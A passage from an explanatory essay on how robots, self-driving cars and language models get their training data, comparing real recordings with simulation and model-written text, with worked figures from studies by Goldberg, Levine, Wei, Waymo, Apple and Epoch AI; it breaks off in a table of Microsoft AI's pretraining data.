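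The recordings do have to contain evidence of the mechanisms that matter. A model trained only on videos of dry laundry might correctly predict how an unfamiliar shirt folds on an unfamiliar table, but it would have no basis for predicting how damp cotton clings. An engineer could add clinging to a hand-written simulator using a textbook equation, but the makers of a world model would normally need footage of damp cloth. General video may include some, but it is less likely to include the forces on a robot's fingers. Ye and colleagues list touch, failures and recoveries among the kinds of robot data that remain scarce.

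## What real robot data adds, and how much simulation can replace

Robot data is scarce because, until recently, few people had a reason to record it. Text, photographs and video accumulated for other purposes, but they don't include the motor commands that a robot has to learn to produce. Developers mostly collect these commands by *teleoperation*, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through a task such as folding a towel. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys real and synthetic robot datasets and finds a persistent trade-off between fidelity and cost.

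### The 100,000-year gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated the size of the shortage in three steps:

1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.
2. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 contained about one year of recordings, which many robots had gathered in under a year.
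3. At that rate, collecting as much robot data would take 100,000 years.

Goldberg takes the first figure from a post on X by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. He does not derive it, but a rough calculation gives a similar result. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read 131 million words a year and need about 86,000 years to finish.

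The size of the gap depends heavily on measuring data in hours. The reader in this example takes in fewer than six tokens a second. A robot-control network such as π0 turns each camera image into 256 tokens, so one camera taking 15 images a second supplies 3,840 tokens a second. In tokens, a year of robot video would equal about 690 years of reading, and the gap would shrink to about 145 years. But token counts overstate how much information the video contains, because each image is almost the same as the one before. Neither hours nor tokens measure how much a robot can learn from an hour of practice.

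The third step also assumes that collection never speeds up. If developers doubled the amount they collected each year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year. A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock would collect that much in one year. Robots also don't have to learn everything from robot data. Many control networks start from a vision-language model that has already learned from the internet what objects such as cups look like, so they may need far less than 100,000 years of robot data.

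By late 2026, developers had reported one dataset of about 20,000 hours (2.3 years) from two-armed robots and another of more than 100,000 hours (about 11 years) from handheld grippers. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, had collected 22 years of data in four years from package-sorting machines. These machines had handled more than 100 million packages, at about seven seconds each. The collections are much larger than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's estimate, but package sorting covers only a narrow range of skills, and a handheld gripper records a person's movements instead of a robot's.

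Goldberg does not expect simulation or internet video to close the gap soon. He says simulated practice works well for robots that fly or walk but is unreliable for handling objects, because contact is hard to simulate. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but software cannot yet recover precise finger movements from it.

### Levine's case against substitutes

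Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, made a more general argument in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* about any substitute for a robot's own experience, including simulation, videos of people and recordings from handheld grippers. The argument has three premises.

The first premise is that a substitute helps only where behaviour that works in it also works on the real robot. A simulated robot may learn to open a drawer by pulling its handle, which also works in reality, or by pressing on the front panel, which works only because the simulated friction is unrealistically high.

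The second premise is that people have to create this overlap by hand. They choose the friction settings, design a gripper that resembles the robot's, or decide how a human finger should correspond to a metal one. How well the policy works depends on how well they make these choices. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, a study of robots trained on both kinds of data, also reports that moving a policy from simulation to the real world often takes substantial human effort.

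The third premise is that stronger models are better at telling substitute data from real data, so less of what they learn from one carries over to the other. Developers can hide the differences, for example by withholding a camera view that would show a human hand, but this also withholds information the robot could use. Levine concludes that substitutes can supplement real data but not replace it.

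Levine said in the comments that quite a few readers found the essay obvious, with about half thinking it obviously right and half obviously wrong. One reader objected that Levine had avoided the question of how much real practice a learner needs. Using Levine's tennis example, the reader pointed out that players build most of their skill through drills and then move on to strong opponents. The reader accepted that real practice is necessary, but if drills supply most of the skill, a small amount of real data may be enough.

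Another reader suggested that simulators might improve faster than models learn to spot their flaws, as image generators have. The same reader proposed training models on increasingly synthetic data to test whether their performance falls. The second premise is also open to objection, because some of what engineers write into a simulator, such as the conservation of energy, is a fact about the world rather than an arbitrary design choice, so it need not become a limit later.

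The third premise has a gap, because a model can distinguish two settings without learning unrelated behaviour for each. Someone who drives in both Britain and France knows which side of the road to use in each, but steers and brakes the same way in both.

Levine later described how stronger models could benefit more from simulation. In an interview with Patel, published as *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he compared a trainee pilot in a flight simulator with someone playing a flying game. The pilot uses the simulator to prepare for flying a real aircraft, whereas a model trained on several kinds of data just tries to master each of them. Levine suggested that a model with a strong grounding in real data would be better at using simulated data, as language models are with synthetic text. This is compatible with the essay's conclusion, since the model still needs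 real data first, but it is in tension with the premise that stronger models transfer less.

### Training on both at once

Co-training offers a way to test this premise. Instead of training in simulation and then moving to the real robot, a developer trains one policy on a mixture, minimising

L = a L_real + (1 − a) L_sim

where L_real and L_sim are the policy's average errors in predicting the demonstrated actions in the real and simulated data. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the probability of drawing each training example from the real data. With 50 real demonstrations, 2,000 simulated ones and a = 0.5, each real demonstration counts 40 times as much as a simulated one. Without this weighting, the simulated data would dominate the training.

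*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied co-training on a single task. A robot arm used a cylindrical rod and images from two cameras to push a T-shaped block across a table to a marked position. A person steered the real arm to produce 10, 50 or 150 demonstrations, and a planning program produced 500 or 2,000 in simulation. For each combination, the researchers trained policies with several values of a and tested each policy in 20 real trials.

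| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data alone | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | No clear change |

Ten real demonstrations plus simulated data did about as well as 50 real demonstrations alone. The best mixtures probably look slightly better than they are, because each was chosen for having the highest of several noisy scores. But with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture tested beat real data alone. Performance dropped sharply as the share of real data approached zero, so even a little of it was valuable. Training on both kinds of data together worked better than training on simulated data first and then fine-tuning on real data.

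To measure these effects more precisely, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator that had different physics, lighting and demonstrations. They could then give each policy 200 trials and use up to 4,000 demonstrations from the first simulator. Adding data from the first simulator raised success rates until they levelled off, and only more data from the second simulator raised the level at which they plateaued.

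The policies' errors on unseen demonstrations from the target environment fell in a regular way. If S is the number of simulated demonstrations and T the number from the target environment, the average squared error in the predicted actions was roughly proportional to

S^(−0.285) × T^(−0.587)

Doubling S therefore reduces the error by 18%, and doubling T reduces it by 33%. Under the formula, halving the target data would require about four times as much simulated data to keep the error constant, and cutting it to a tenth would require about 115 times as much. On a second measure of error on the same unseen demonstrations, halving the target data required only 2.3 times as much simulated data.

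These rates apply to one task and one pair of simulators. A low error in predicted actions does not guarantee success. The error also seemed to flatten slightly at the largest values of S.

To explain the plateau, Wei and colleagues compared each action of a co-trained policy with the most similar examples in its training data. On the real robot, most of the closest matches were real demonstrations, even though the policy had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. The simulated examples mattered mainly in positions that the real demonstrations had missed. Once those gaps are filled, adding more simulated examples helps little. A policy with only ten real demonstrations also has too few examples of how the block moves in the real world.

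To test whether good policies represent simulation and reality differently, the team trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart from the networks' internal activity. The classifiers were always right when given the processed camera images, and still right in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the policy, when given activity from the last layer before the action. The networks could have discarded this information by that layer if it were not useful.

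The policies needed this information because the right action differed between the two environments. When the researchers made the simulated images match the target environment perfectly but left the physics different, success fell slightly. Adding an explicit label for the environment restored it. When the physics matched as well, making the images identical improved performance. Matching the physics alone raised success by 15.5% compared with the smallest physics error they tested. Developers can therefore leave some visual differences in place, but errors in the physics considerably reduce success, at least in a task that depends on contact.

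The experiments support only half of Levine's third premise, because good policies distinguished simulated from real data but still learned from both. The networks were small and trained on only one task, so the results don't show whether transfer would decline in much larger models.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theory and further experiments. It finds that performance depends mainly on whether the network's internal representations of simulated and real scenes are similar enough for skills to carry over, but distinct enough for the network to adjust its actions. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reduces the share of real data further, with a method that relies mainly on simulation and needs only a few real demonstrations.

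### A model pretrained on simulated robots

The strongest evidence that simulation can replace real robot data comes from pretraining, the broad first stage of training before a model learns particular tasks. For *InternData-A1*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated about 637,000 simulated trajectories, totaling 7,434 hours, in which four kinds of robot performed 70 tasks in 227 rooms. People wrote a script for each of 18 skills, such as picking, pouring and folding. Software combined the skills into tasks, planned the arm movements, and kept only successful attempts.

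The team then trained a network with the same design as Physical Intelligence's π0. Its vision and language parts came from PaliGemma, a model already trained on images and text, but the part that produces actions started from random weights and learned only from simulated robots. The official π0 had learned from the company's private real-robot data. The researchers fine-tuned both models identically and tested them on 49 simulated two-arm tasks. They also pretrained the same network on three other public datasets. The table gives success rates as percentages, including results on two real tasks for the public datasets.

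| Robot data used in pretraining | Source | Simulated tasks, tidy scenes | Simulated tasks, cluttered scenes | Real: sorting rubbish | Real: passing a bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Official π0 | Real | 55.0 | 20.0 | – | – |
| Open X-Embodiment | Real | 32.5 | 11.0 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| AgiBot World | Real | 52.5 | 12.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| RoboCasa | Simulated | 50.0 | 11.0 | 23.3 | 13.3 |
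| InternData-A1 | Simulated | 60.0 | 26.5 | 90.0 | 60.0 |

The simulated tests may favour a model trained on simulated images, so the real-world tests are more informative. On five everyday tasks, such as heating a sandwich, the model pretrained in simulation beat the official π0 by an average of 6.2 percentage points. With 150 trials per model, the standard error of the difference could be almost six points, so the two may be equally good. They also performed similarly on four harder tasks: folding cloth, sorting small industrial parts, unscrewing a bottle cap and zipping a bag.

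Tian and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that synthetic data alone can match the strongest real dataset in pretraining. "Alone" applies only to the robot data used in pretraining. Before the real tests, both models were trained for another 30,000 steps on the everyday tasks and 100,000 on the harder ones. Tian and colleagues do not specify what data these steps used, or how much. They describe some of the harder tasks as involving objects, skills and a robot new to both models, so the final performance must have depended partly on the later data. The result shows that pretraining on simulated data can prepare a model for fine-tuning as well as pretraining on real data does, but not that the model could have done all nine tasks without real demonstrations.

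The comparison with public datasets also needs some care because sorting rubbish is one of the 70 tasks in InternData-A1, which includes 4,579 simulated examples of it with the same type of robot as in the real test. This may explain much of the 90% success rate. There was still a large gap between the two simulated datasets. RoboCasa did almost as well as AgiBot World in simulated tests but much worse on the real robots, so a good score in simulation was a poor guide to a dataset's value. Tian and colleagues attribute InternData-A1's advantage to its realistic images and its size.

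In a separate experiment, the researchers started from the model pretrained in simulation and trained some versions on 200 real demonstrations of a task and others on 200 to 1,600 simulated ones. For sorting rubbish and wiping stains, 200 simulated demonstrations worked about as well as 200 real ones. For flipping a package on a moving conveyor and picking a named object, matching the 200 real ones took about 1,600. Each real demonstration was therefore worth about one to eight simulated ones, depending on the task. The simulation used the same joint controls as the real robots and closely matched their camera positions, but it only roughly matched the backgrounds and lighting.

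Each simulated episode cost less than a third of a cent, and 1,600 cost under $5, not counting the work of building the simulator. But robots trained on simulated demonstrations instead of real ones were still unreliable. On six more tasks with 500 simulated demonstrations each, success rates ranged from 50% for making a sandwich to 87% for closing a microwave. The researchers chose all ten tasks from the 70 in the dataset, so the results may not represent the other 60.

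Simulation at this speed could produce enough hours of data to fill Goldberg's gap. Eight graphics cards produced 209.7 hours of robot data a day, so about 92,000 cards could produce 100,000 years of it in one year, for about $225 million at the reported cost per episode. But most of those years would repeat the same 70 tasks. When Tian and colleagues left out the simple pick-and-place tasks, which made up 31% of the data, the success rate in tidy scenes fell only from 58% to 57%. When they instead left out tasks with doors, lids and drawers, which made up only 12%, it fell to 55.5%. They suspect that variety of movement matters most, but have not tested this rigorously.

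InternData-A1 also partly supports Levine's second premise. People had to refine the scripts for each new skill, and the team found it hard to simulate very dexterous tasks such as tying shoelaces or threading a needle. By contrast, a real robot can record any task that a person can steer it through.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Even real demonstrations have limits. They contain few of the robot's own mistakes, and a robot that copies them works as slowly as the people who steered it. Robots can go beyond their demonstrations by practising with reinforcement learning, which Physical Intelligence uses after imitation. Levine told Patel that imitation has to provide a starting point because a robot that knows nothing about a task takes far too long to learn from its own experience. Language models are trained in the same order, first to predict human text and then on the results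 of their own attempts.

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a method called Recap for training its robots in this way. It has four stages:

1. *Practice.* The robot attempts a task by itself. A person sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, and the system records both the attempt and the correction.
2. *Prediction.* A network learns from all the recordings to estimate how much longer the task will take from any given moment, with a large penalty if the attempt is likely to fail.
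3. *Labelling.* A program uses these estimates to label each stretch of movement as good or bad. If the estimate falls from 60 seconds to 40 in the course of ten seconds, the robot has progressed faster than expected, and the movement counts as good. If it falls only to 55, the movement counts as bad.
4. *Training.* The policy learns to reproduce all the movements, with the labels among its inputs. When the robot goes back to work, it always receives the label for good movements.

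The labels let the robot learn from failed attempts without copying them. Unlike ordinary imitation, they also reward speed, because doing the same thing faster reduces the estimated time further. Corrections count as good, so the robot collects examples of how to recover from its own errors.

Physical Intelligence tested the method on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. Unless failures were very common at the start, most of the throughput gain must have come from faster work. If a robot makes 30 attempts an hour and fails in 20% of them, it succeeds 24 times. Halving the failure rate would raise this to 27. To double its successes to 48, the robot would also have to make about 53 attempts an hour, cutting the time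 per attempt from 120 seconds to 68.

These are the company's own results, comparing robots before and after real practice. They show that real practice can improve on what robots learn from real demonstrations, but not how much of that improvement could have come from simulated practice. To find out for espresso or damp laundry, a developer would first have to build an accurate enough simulator.

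People can also teach a working robot without steering it. Levine told Patel that while developing π0.5, the company found that once the model was good enough, it could improve further from spoken-style instructions, such as to pick up the cup and put it in the sink. Levine also thinks robots have an advantage over chatbots in learning from mistakes, because a badly folded shirt is easy to notice and refold, while a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out.

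This kind of learning could ease the data shortage if robots did it while doing paid work. Goldberg and Levine both expect a *data flywheel*, in which working robots collect data that improves them, so people give them more work. Robotaxis and Ambi's sorting machines already operate this way. The sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in to help. Data from sorting also helped Ambi develop machines that stack packages, which is a different skill.

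Getting started is difficult because nobody will use a general-purpose robot that does not yet work. Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, such as hand-written motion planners, to make robots reliable enough to sell for narrow jobs. Levine also wants to begin with narrow jobs but relies more on learned models. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, also of Physical Intelligence, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that what has held robots back is a lack of intelligence, not a lack of suitable hardware.

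The two approaches imply different schedules. Goldberg believes that learned models will eventually produce general-purpose robots but doubts that investors will wait for them. In 2025, Levine's median estimate was five years until robots could run a household by themselves. In May 2026, he said on the podcast Automated that better robot models needed an industrial effort as well as laboratory science.

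## Self-driving cars: real miles and simulated miles

Driving does not have the data shortage that holds back household robots, because every mile a person drives demonstrates the task, and developers have been recording such miles for well over a decade. A car is also fairly easy to simulate, because it rolls on a mostly flat surface and should touch nothing else. In 2021 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported 20 million miles of driving on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, figures that Lee cites in Understanding AI. The hardest thing to simulate is other people, who react to what the car does.

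### From a recorded drive to a simulated test

A self-driving car's log contains the position and speed of everything its sensors detected. In a *replay* test, a program puts new driving software into the recorded scene and moves everyone else exactly as they moved originally. This works until the new software departs from the original drive. Suppose the car was travelling at 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software brakes at 3 metres per second squared for a junction the original car drove straight through. The replayed car behind cannot react, so it hits the car in front 3.7 seconds later.

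Engineers can also alter the recording, for example by adding a cyclist or sending the car down a different street. Methods that rebuild a scene from its original images break down if the car strays far from the recorded route, because no camera captured what is there. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model meant to fill such gaps. It builds on Genie 3 and generates both camera images and the readings of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. Engineers can use it to check whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first, or to turn ordinary dashcam footage into a scene as Waymo's sensors would record it. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. Waymo did not report how accurately the simulated road users behave, or whether its cars drive better after training in simulated scenes.

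Simulated road users that react can follow a formula or a learned policy. A common formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's acceleration to

a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, and s the gap to the car in front. The gap the driver wants, s*, grows with speed and with how fast the two cars are closing. The formula keeps a queue of traffic moving realistically, but a driver who waves someone through has no place in it.

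Learned road users are controlled by networks trained on recordings to predict what people do next. In the Waymo study *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested driving models among a mix of replayed and learned road users. Learned ones can respond in more varied ways than the formula allows, but recordings are a poor guide to how people behave in situations they don't include. Lee's example is a police officer directing traffic. An accurate simulation would have to reproduce how the officer thinks as well as how the officer moves.

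### The arithmetic of rare events

Simulation can supply far more practice with rare, dangerous events than any fleet can. Suppose such an event happens once in 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 20 million miles would encounter it twice on average, with a 14% chance (e⁻²) of never encountering it. A simulator can stage the event a million times, with different weather, speeds and road layouts.

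But someone has to know to include the event. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event, each of which happens once in 10 billion miles, so a fleet encounters one of them every 10 million miles on average. After 271 million miles, roughly Waymo's driverless total by mid-2026, it would have encountered about 27, nearly all of different kinds. Even if engineers simulated each of those a million times, about 97% of the strange events the fleet encountered next would be of kinds they hadn't simulated. The software would handle those only if training on one kind helped with another. A world model trained on general video could add to the kinds of event engineers simulate, since people have filmed many things that Waymo's cars have never encountered.

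The simulated people also have to behave like real people. If drivers who found themselves on the wrong side of the road swerved to their own right 80% of the time, a developer could not learn this from two recordings. Both drivers would swerve right 64% of the time if the true rate were 80%, but also 25% of the time if it were 50%. The developer would have to guess the rate, and a million simulated encounters would reproduce that guess, much as a billion simulated coin tosses reproduce whatever bias the programmer gave the coin.

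### Waymo's record and Lee's list

Waymo's real mileage has grown rapidly since 2021. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo's first 10 million miles took ten years and the next 10 million only one. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*, it operated in 15 US metropolitan areas that autumn and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week. In May 2024, it gave about 50,000 a week.

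Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

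Because the first row includes only three crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15% of the human rate. The second row corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's injury crash rate was 96% lower than the human rate for crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% lower for rear-end crashes.

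Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human benchmarks also exclude freeways, so the comparison does not show how safely Waymo's cars drive there.

Lee listed three weaknesses: driving on freeways, following directions from police officers and firefighters, and coping with complex or unusual traffic patterns. Waymo later opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Miami, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo stopped these rides in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began to restore them in late July.

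The same problem soon returned. On 5 November three driverless Waymos entered a freeway construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and that the company suspended freeway rides everywhere. Waymo emphasised that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo had overcome the first weakness on Lee's list, but it then lost its freeway service because of problems that closely resemble the other two.

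Waymo has not made public how much real and simulated driving each contributed to its freeway service. The recordings that Baniodeh and colleagues used include freeways, construction zones, road closures and emergency vehicles, all with a trained person driving. Waymo's demonstrations of its world model include fast freeway traffic. The November failures therefore cannot be explained by nobody having thought of construction zones. A developer can know about a situation and have data on it, and the software may still not handle it reliably. During the suspension, Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

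### What more recordings buy

Baniodeh and colleagues measured how driving models improve with more real data and computation. Their dataset held 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. They trained 84 models, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, based on the previous five seconds.

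Prediction error fell steadily as computation grew. For an amount of computation C, the best model size was proportional to C^0.63 and the best number of training examples to C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best model was therefore about 4.3 times as large and needed about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so driving needed far more data relative to model size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, and it takes many hours of driving data to capture the less common manoeuvres.

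Models with lower prediction error also drove better in simulation. The researchers gave the models a route to follow in 30-second scenes, and the number of failures fell as training computation increased. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so a model that drove better than the human but much faster would have failed.

Recordings of other people's cars were useful too. Models trained without the Waymo car's own movements could still predict them reasonably well. Ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by a safety driver. Waymo's own cars made all the recordings, so footage from another kind of vehicle might be less useful.

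The study used no miles that Waymo's software had driven itself, so it supports the value of human demonstrations but doesn't show what the hundreds of millions of driverless miles add. The curve also began to flatten at the largest budgets. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether the models were nearing the limit of how well anyone can predict traffic, or whether the limited dataset or simplified inputs were the cause.

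### Learning to drive without human examples

Apple researchers tried the opposite approach. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, without recordings of human driving. Training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres (about a billion miles) in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the whole run cost under $8,000.

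The simulator is simple, with eight maps containing a total of 136 kilometres of road, which the program stretches, skews and flips to create variety. Up to 150 road users share a map, and one small network controls them all. Each receives a reward for reaching its destination and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. The program varies the size of these rewards and penalties between road users, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network receives no information about which kind of driver it is facing, so it has to learn to cope with all of them.

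The cars learned slowly. In a test where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one, they succeeded reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of practice. No person could drive that far, but the simulator covered 7.2 million kilometres an hour.

The team then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks. CARLA uses invented towns and hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic. The policy beat the best previous result on each, even though those results came from systems trained or designed for that benchmark. It collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios (1.3%) and 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios (0.4%). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five, all in Waymax. In most of the others, the scene began with two road users already overlapping, or a simulated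 car swerved into the policy's car.

These causes show how little of the real world the benchmarks contain. Variants of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other vehicles in both nuPlan and Waymax, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their policy as driving among recorded human drivers. In Waymax, those vehicles followed the paths that real drivers had taken, but the model set their speed. The policy never had to deal with a person reacting to it. Each scenario also lasted at most 14 seconds and covered less than 100 metres, so all the Waymax scenarios together total less than 4,500 kilometres, whereas American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash.

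In a longer test, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. This figure is not comparable with the human one, because copies of the same policy drove every vehicle, with their settings adjusted to put safety first.

The benchmarks also gave the policy a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. The nuPlan and Waymax lists contained some real errors, such as missing traffic lights, which the policy tolerated. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make claims about such policies on real roads until someone transfers one to a car. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) takes a step towards this by training through self-play on simulated camera images.

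*SHRED* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW's pedestrians and cyclists obey the same equations of motion as its cars. Those equations do not allow a pedestrian to stop suddenly or step sideways, as real pedestrians can. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own way of moving, still without using human recordings. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results with other software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies performed worse than the original.

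Self-play has a further difficulty in traffic because drivers have to agree with one another, whereas a Go program only has to beat its opponent. When two cars meet in a narrow street, both are safe as long as one gives way, and it doesn't matter which. Copies of one policy can therefore settle on a rule that no human driver follows. *SPACeR* (2025) names this drift away from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It rewards the policy for behaviour that is likely under a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also adds a small amount of human driving data. More simulated miles cannot replace the human recordings here, because the penalties for crashing do not determine who should go first.

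### Tesla's miles

Tesla has access to far more cars than Waymo because its customers drive with its assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Its unsupervised record is much shorter. The company counted 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles in July 2026 and 1 million by early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). By 18 October the total was 3.1 million, more than two-thirds of it in Austin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. That would fit the earlier growth, when the total roughly tripled every six weeks, but Kothari notes that Tesla did not make clear whether the figure includes supervised driving.

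Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in the 3.1 million miles. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a fleet as safe as human drivers would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having no injury crashes. The distance is still too short to draw much of a conclusion about pedestrians and cyclists. Human drivers would have hit an average of just over 0.5 of them, so more often than not they would have hit no one.

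Much less is public about the customer fleet as a source of training data. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, reports that the share of supervised miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Motorhead also argues that crashes have risen faster than mileage. City driving is harder, so this shift could raise the overall crash rate even if the software had improved on every type of road. Because a person supervises each car, the crash rate measures the driver and the software together. None of these figures shows how many customer miles Tesla records, how many it trains on, or how much they improve the software.

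### Why the two companies are not an experiment

Tesla's and Waymo's safety records cannot show whether real or simulated training data makes a fleet safer. Waymo relies heavily on both kinds of data, and the companies differ in other ways that affect safety. Waymo's cars carry lidar, while Tesla's system relies on cameras. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that Tesla's robotaxis run at low speed inside fixed boundaries and stay off freeways. Most of Tesla's driverless miles come from Texas, whereas more than half of Waymo's come from California. Each company also compares its crashes with its own estimate of human crashes.

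In a controlled test, developers would train the same network for the same car on different mixtures of real and simulated driving, then run each version on the same roads. Wei and colleagues did this for a robot arm pushing a block, with 20 real trials per policy. Cars would need far more trials. At Waymo's current rate of about one serious-injury crash every 90 million miles, each version would have to drive about 900 million miles to record ten. Developers can compare versions on common errors such as hard braking much sooner, but they have to rely largely on simulation to compare them on the rarest and worst crashes.

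## Human writing compared with text written by models

Language models, like Waymo's driving models, start by learning to predict what people did next, but they learn from text. In pretraining, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training reduces the *loss*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the writer used.

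A model needs knowledge to reach a low loss. To predict the number after "ethanol boils at", it must have learned the boiling point, which somebody once measured, and to predict the last line of a worked calculation, it needs some of the method. Pretraining therefore gives a model with no contact with the world what billions of people learned from theirs. It also passes on their errors, because a model lowers its loss by predicting a myth that most pages repeat.

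Models usually need to see a fact more than once to learn it. Forethought points out that models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most of them, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs rather than from the paper that introduced it. Useless text also interferes with learning. *It's All Training* (2026), which presents a training set written by models, cites an experiment in which mixing seven parts of junk with one part of useful text cut a network's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20.

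### The stock of human text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much public text people have written. The revision assumes that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens, and allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median to 510 trillion. Developers have to discard most of this text because it is repetitive or poor, but they can train on the rest several times. After both adjustments, Epoch AI's summary of the revised study, published under the same title, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

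Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would use the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, a rate that would have brought them to about 58 trillion in 2026. The published figures are lower. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a personal list of numbers from developers' reports, gives 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 and about 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 30 trillion for the model of that name. Each figure is roughly a tenth of the estimated stock. Some developers keep their figures secret, so the largest training sets may be bigger.

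The total does not show shortages of particular kinds of text. Microsoft AI used only human writing for pretraining and published what it had and what it used.

| Kind of text | Unique tokens (trillions) | Tokens used in training (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
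| Other PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| Other web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

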